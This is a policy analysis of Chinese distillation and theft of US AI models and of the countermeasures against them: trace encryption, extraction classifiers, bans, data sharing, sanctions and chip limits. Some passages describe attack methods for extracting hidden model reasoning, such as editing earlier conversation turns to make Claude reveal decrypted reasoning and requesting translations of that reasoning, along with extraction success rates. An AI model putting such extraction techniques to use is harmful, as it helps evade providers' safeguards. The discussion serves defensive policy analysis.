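DeepSeek released R1 as an open model seven months after Aschenbrenner's essay, and open models then stayed within several months of the frontier. DeepSeek may have trained on OpenAI's outputs, but no one has shown that it needed a stolen method. If a capable follower can rediscover a method that quickly, both secrecy and theft matter less than Aschenbrenner thought.

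*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar argument into a dated story. A fictional US company, OpenBrain, uses its models to speed up its own research, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is short of chips. Chinese spies expect only one chance to steal OpenBrain's model weights, because the company would notice the theft and tighten its security. They can take Agent-1, which speeds up research on algorithms by about half, or wait for a better model and risk being locked out. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the speed of that research. Later in the story, DeepCent is about two months behind OpenBrain.

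Much of the scenario for 2026 can now be compared with what happened.

| *AI 2027*'s picture of 2026 | The position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China trails by about six months | Roughly six to eight months on a broad measure |
| China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power | Estimates of 10 and 14 per cent |
| The leading US company reaches security level SL3 by mid-2026 | Press reports put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 |
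| China begins to nationalise AI research | Its AI companies still compete with each other |
| AI speeds up the leader's work on algorithms by half, early in the year | Anthropic's overall progress roughly doubled in speed over the year to October, mostly because of AI by the end |

In the scenario, the theft does not happen until 2027, and nobody has reported a real one like it. AI Futures Project still finds such a theft plausible. In its later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, DeepCent trails by over six months and again steals Agent-2.

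The estimate of Anthropic's speed comes from METR's eleven-week study. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of their scenario. They now expect an AI to outperform whole teams of human researchers in 2027.

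But their forecasts have changed a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75. As late as April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace human programmers in mid-2028. Before METR's study, even their most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 per cent. The new dates deserve some weight, but they could easily change again.

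If the acceleration is real, it makes a lead of any given length more valuable, even without a theft. At double speed, a US company would make as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. A Chinese company still advancing at the old rate would fall further behind every month, so it would have a stronger reason to steal.

A stolen model would not necessarily let it keep up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why more labour alone speeds up research less than one might expect. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

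pace of research on algorithms = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Quadrupling labour then only doubles the pace. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers may need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI to double the company's overall progress, partly because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much stealing the leader's model could speed up a follower. Suppose the leader's researchers get that tenfold boost. The follower has the same number of researchers without the boost, and a tenth of the computing power, so its pace is √(0.1 × 0.1), or a tenth of the leader's. If it steals the model and gets the whole boost, its pace rises to √(1 × 0.1), or about a third of the leader's. That is about three times as fast as before, but still slow enough that in the earlier illustration the old lag would return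 after about seven months. The real boost would probably be smaller, because the follower would need chips to run the stolen model as well as to test research ideas.

This makes the scenario Aschenbrenner fears less likely to play out in full, but it doesn't make the theft harmless. Seven months could be a very long time if AI research were moving several times faster than it is now.

### Chips, secrets and adoption

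The arithmetic supports a broader objection that computing power may matter more than secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that more and better chips supply about 60 per cent of the yearly growth in effective computing power, on a logarithmic scale, and that better algorithms supply the rest. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms. A rival that learned every American idea at once but got no more chips would miss more than half of the growth.

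That is a good reason to doubt that stolen ideas could put China ahead, but a weaker reason to dismiss the theft of a finished model, because the thief skips training, the step that most needs the chips.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries gain economic power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, by spreading it through the whole economy. Inventing it first, or dominating the new industry that sells it, matters less. His main example is the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemistry, but the United States overtook other economies because it spread machine-based manufacturing more widely, a process that took decades. Its large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers mattered more than a few brilliant laboratories.

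On this view, a six-month lead is short compared with the time companies take to reorganise their work around AI. A country with slightly older models and better-trained users could gain more than one with the newest models. Jeffrey Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, so stolen weights would not fix its main problem. Cheap open models might help it more, because any Chinese company can adapt them.

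Jeffrey Ding's cases come from technologies that could not improve themselves. If AI soon does most AI research, a few months could open a gap too large for better adoption to close, and Aschenbrenner's argument would become more relevant than Ding's. Naam's data from OpenAI and Google are evidence against that happening very soon, while METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence for it. Ding's argument is probably the more reliable one for economic growth at present. It is much less reassuring about hacking, because an intelligence agency can use a new model against a foreign network without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

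## Which measures slow the transfer, and what do they cost?

The cheapest way for US companies to slow distillation is to make a model's hidden reasoning harder to extract. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened these defences in autumn 2026, which may already have delayed one Chinese model. Limiting China's access to computing power probably delays its developers for longer, but it costs more and risks retaliation.

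### Finding the distillers

CNAS lists four kinds of clues that a customer may be distilling a model: what the customer asks for, who they claim to be, where their requests come from, and how they use the account over time. A company can check identities and payment details when someone opens an account, then watch for odd behaviour. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

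Transfer stations hide most of these clues, but they can't hide the request, because the model has to read it. Bans haven't driven the stations out of business. According to CNAS, one operator, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its normal expenses. The agencies say that when a US company blocks one route, Chinese companies switch automatically to another.

Bans make copying more expensive. OpenAI blocks thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's defences. But operators have replaced banned accounts within hours, so the number of bans reflects enforcement effort more than how much distillation the bans prevent. Honest customers give up some privacy and may be banned by mistake, especially if they run many agents, whose traffic can look like distillation. Toner warns that many possible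 measures would wrongly flag legitimate use.

### Locking away the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on protecting reasoning traces, which seem to be most useful to a rival. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by the journalist 许 on Anthropic's defences, describes a test with student models trained on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test. One trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent, which means it failed 44 per cent more problems. Further reinforcement learning might close some of that gap, as it did in Javaheri and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

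Customers return Claude's encrypted reasoning with their next message so that the model can continue its work. Distillers found they could edit an earlier part of the conversation and get Claude to print the decrypted text. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that the reasoning comes back with exactly the instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error or, if the developer prefers, discards the reasoning. On the newest models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it, so distillers can't easily move the reasoning they have collected to a new account after a ban.

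The check covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Exempting older accounts spares existing customers some work, but a distiller could avoid the check on those four models by buying or stealing one.

Anthropic also uses a classifier, a separate program that recognises attempts at extraction, such as a request to translate earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that this figure refers to reasoning tokens, so distillers may still be collecting ordinary answers in bulk. Anthropic also can't count extraction it fails to recognise.

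In OpenAI's published tests of its own models, attackers extracted reasoning about earlier requests in 54.0 per cent of attempts on GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra, O'Shei reports. The success rate for reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to DoNews. At 0.9 per cent, a distiller needs about 111 attempts for each success. If an attempt costs 3 cents, 800,000 traces would cost about $2.7 million, compared with $44,000 at a success rate of 54 per cent. A large company could afford that, though so many failures would probably get its accounts banned. These averages may make the defence look stronger than it is, because a distiller who finds one technique that works can repeat it until OpenAI notices.

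Cutting extraction by 99 per cent would cut its value by less than 99 per cent, because the first few thousand traces are worth far more than the last few million. If each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had yielded a trace, a 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million, almost twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its small models. Many of those exchanges were probably repetitive agent traffic, so the useful remainder would be smaller. Still, training on 920 examples brought a Qwen student model most of the way to R1's level in competition mathematics.

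The best evidence of an effect in China comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that Z.AI had then hoped to release the model by the end of the year. That suggests a delay of a month or two, only partly due to the safeguards. This is one anonymous account of one model, and AI companies often miss deadlines even when rivals do nothing to slow them.

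The defences also reduce US companies' revenue and create work for their customers. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Each trillion would have brought in $5 million to $25 million at Claude Opus 4.6's list prices. Honest developers have to change software that edits conversations, such as tools that shorten a long session before it exceeds the model's limit.

The classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, but extraction attempts may be rare too. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt and the classifier catches them all. Among a million requests, it would correctly block 1,000 and wrongly block up to 999, so almost half of the blocked requests could be legitimate. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so customers whose requests are wrongly blocked pay too.

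O'Shei objects that hiding reasoning makes agents harder to supervise. A reasoning trace is often the first sign that an agent has misunderstood its instructions, and a customer who can't see it may discover the mistake only after the agent has deleted something. This is probably the most serious drawback for honest users, though summaries of the reasoning partly reduce it.

### Giving suspected copiers worse answers

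The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. It is hard to do this without also making the responses less useful to people. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that the best existing methods significantly worsen the teacher, the model being copied, and proposed having a second model rewrite its reasoning traces instead. Companies can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern that the student, the model trained on the responses, picks up and that later helps prove where it learned. But most watermarks produce enough false alarms that a copier can deny having copied.

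Copiers have adapted here as well. The agencies say Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. Mild damage may not matter much, since Javaheri and colleagues' student models recovered from it almost fully. There is no public evidence that altered answers have slowed a Chinese developer.

Secret changes also make it harder for customers to trust a model. In June Anthropic announced hidden limits on using Fable 5 to develop competing models, and estimated that they would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison (2026) believed these were the first hidden limits of this kind the company had announced. A researcher who gets a poor result from a model with hidden limits can't tell whether the idea was bad or the limits made the result worse.

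### Sharing attack data

A distiller can split its requests for the same model among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so that each company sees only part of the campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have therefore been sharing information about attacks through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023 (Urwin, 2026, *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*). If one company bans a network, the others can look for the same payment details or servers.

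CNAS also wants the companies to exchange hashes of suspicious prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and comparing hashes lets two companies see that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. But with an ordinary hash, changing one character of the text produces a completely different code. The method would catch the fixed instructions that some distillers add to millions of requests, but only until they vary the wording.

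Sharing information is cheap, but legal worries limit it. Toner reports that company lawyers advise restraint because competitors who coordinate can break antitrust law. The Stored Communications Act, which restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers, adds to the uncertainty. Amazon also promises cloud customers that it won't show their prompts to the companies whose models they use. A proposed law would allow more sharing, according to the announcement *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. Gaps in the Forum's membership also weaken sharing, because a copier needs only one badly defended model. xAI was not a member when CNAS wrote in June.

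### What Washington has done

The US government has mostly offered help and warnings. In an April memo, the White House science office promised to promote information sharing, help companies detect extraction, and work with them on ways to hold offenders to account, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The September advisory added technical recommendations, but neither document imposed a penalty.

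The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would order an assessment of foreign extraction campaigns, create a public list of the companies responsible, and authorise sanctions on them, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, but in mid-November supporters were still urging Congress to pass it.

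Two other proposals, described in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), concern Chinese models already on the market. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models. A section of the Senate's defence bill would keep models from ten Chinese developers, and models derived from them, out of the Defense Department. These measures might make copying less profitable, but they wouldn't prevent it.

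Many advocates of tougher action want the Commerce Department to put distillers on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. According to Zhou, the department had not listed any company for distillation by mid-October. Listing would probably do little by itself. CNAS points out that the department doesn't treat API access to a model as an export of a controlled item. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025 for its alleged military links, and Anthropic still attributed millions of exchanges to it in summer 2026.

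The Commerce Department's new rule on computing power is a stronger measure. Since 19 November it has required licences meant to limit Chinese companies' access to large numbers of advanced US chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The rule doesn't target distillation, but training on distilled data also takes computing power.

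Distillation has also become one of many grievances in US relations with Beijing. The April memo appeared three weeks before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, The Next Web noted. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "unjustified suppression", according to SC Media. There is little public sign that the two governments have negotiated over distillation itself, but trade talks have limited US enforcement. As part of the trade truce, Washington suspended a rule extending Entity List restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries until November 2026. China could respond to sanctions by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States would struggle to replace, according to Just Security.

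### Why existing law fits badly

Copyright does little to help a US company stop distillation, because an AI system can't be an author. Even if writing a prompt counted as authorship, the author would be the customer, who in these cases is the distiller.

Trade secret law may help more. Toner suggests that using distillation to recreate a rival's training data could count as acquiring a secret by improper means. The argument is stronger for a model's encrypted reasoning, which the company has tried hard to hide, than for its ordinary answers. Technical protection could therefore strengthen a company's case in court.

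According to Just Security, a charge of unauthorised computer access fits more directly when distillers use false credentials. But indictments are hard to enforce against people in China. Contract claims are also hard to enforce, because the party that accepted the terms may be a reseller with a false name. Such operators can also be scattered across several countries. When Microsoft brought a civil case against a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models, the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

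Congress could write a law for this purpose, but it would have to define the offence carefully. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that the House bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. AI companies write those terms, so they could in effect decide which uses of their products lead to federal sanctions.

### Releasing models later

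Delaying a model's release slows distillers, but not hackers or insiders. It can also hide techniques that the product would reveal, much as withholding research papers does.

The delay is expensive. If a company produces a better model every three months and holds each one back for three months, its customers always get the previous generation, while a competitor that releases immediately can sell them the current one. Chinese developers can distil the competitor's model too, so one company's delay does little to protect the US lead unless the others also delay their releases.

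Limited release is a compromise, because selected partners bring in some revenue, find some faults and are easier to monitor than the public. In April Anthropic gave Mythos only to such partners, including Apple, Nvidia, Google and Amazon, mainly because it was worried about the model's hacking skills. Contractors later got into Mythos Preview, which showed that even a restricted model can leak.

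Holding models back also reduces outside scrutiny. If a company uses its best model only to speed up its own research, outsiders may not learn what the model can do or how it fails. Toner argues that companies could give test results, safety plans and data on internal use to the government or to auditors without revealing how they build their models. This would preserve some of the scrutiny, but it would not replace what millions of customers learn by using a model.

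### How hard to push

Just Security argues for tighter controls because private defences only make copying harder, and companies that succeed at copying face no real penalty. It proposes Entity List restrictions first, then targeted sanctions, and finally a freeze on the companies' US property, with clear conditions for lifting each penalty. CNAS would target the transfer stations first, then punish the AI developers if distillation continued.

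Critics fear that broad restrictions on distillation would damage research and competition. Academics often distil commercial models. Nvidia and other signatories of its July letter want narrow legal remedies instead. Toner doubts that anyone knows how much distillation matters or how far companies can prevent it. She thinks a policy aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good if it made US products harder to buy or took staff away from stopping cyberattacks.

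Another view is that any defence only delays the transfer. Beren, the Zyphra researcher, thinks Chinese companies could replace distilled data with work by their own experts, at greater cost. Even Just Security describes a long history of US restrictions and Chinese workarounds. This view fits the evidence best. A delay of a few months can still be valuable when models improve this quickly, but the benefit is temporary, which is a good reason to prefer cheap measures.

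The times in the table are rough estimates. Distillation has probably gained Chinese companies six months at most, and protecting traces stops only part of it, so about three months is a generous upper limit on the delay from protecting them.

| Measure | Delay it might cause | Main cost | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting reasoning traces | Weeks to three months | Refused revenue, extra work for developers, agents that are harder to supervise | Fairly high that extraction has fallen; low on the delay |
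| Account checks and shared attack data | Little alone, but they support the protection of traces | Some privacy, mistaken bans | Low |
| Altered answers | Unknown | Worse answers for customers under false suspicion | Very low |
| Entity listing for distillation | Little, unless it also cuts off chips | Possible retaliation | Moderate |
| Limits on overseas computing power | Up to six months or more per major release | Lost business for chip makers and data centres, possible retaliation | Fairly high that it slows progress; low on the amount |
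| Later release | About a month for each month held back | Revenue and outside scrutiny | High against distillation, if all leading US companies take part |

Protecting traces and sharing attack data gain the most time for their cost, and would be worthwhile even if they gained only a few weeks. Limits on overseas computing power could gain much more time, but the estimate for Moonshot assumes it loses all access. Chinese companies will look for other chips, and their business may help build up suppliers that Washington can't control.
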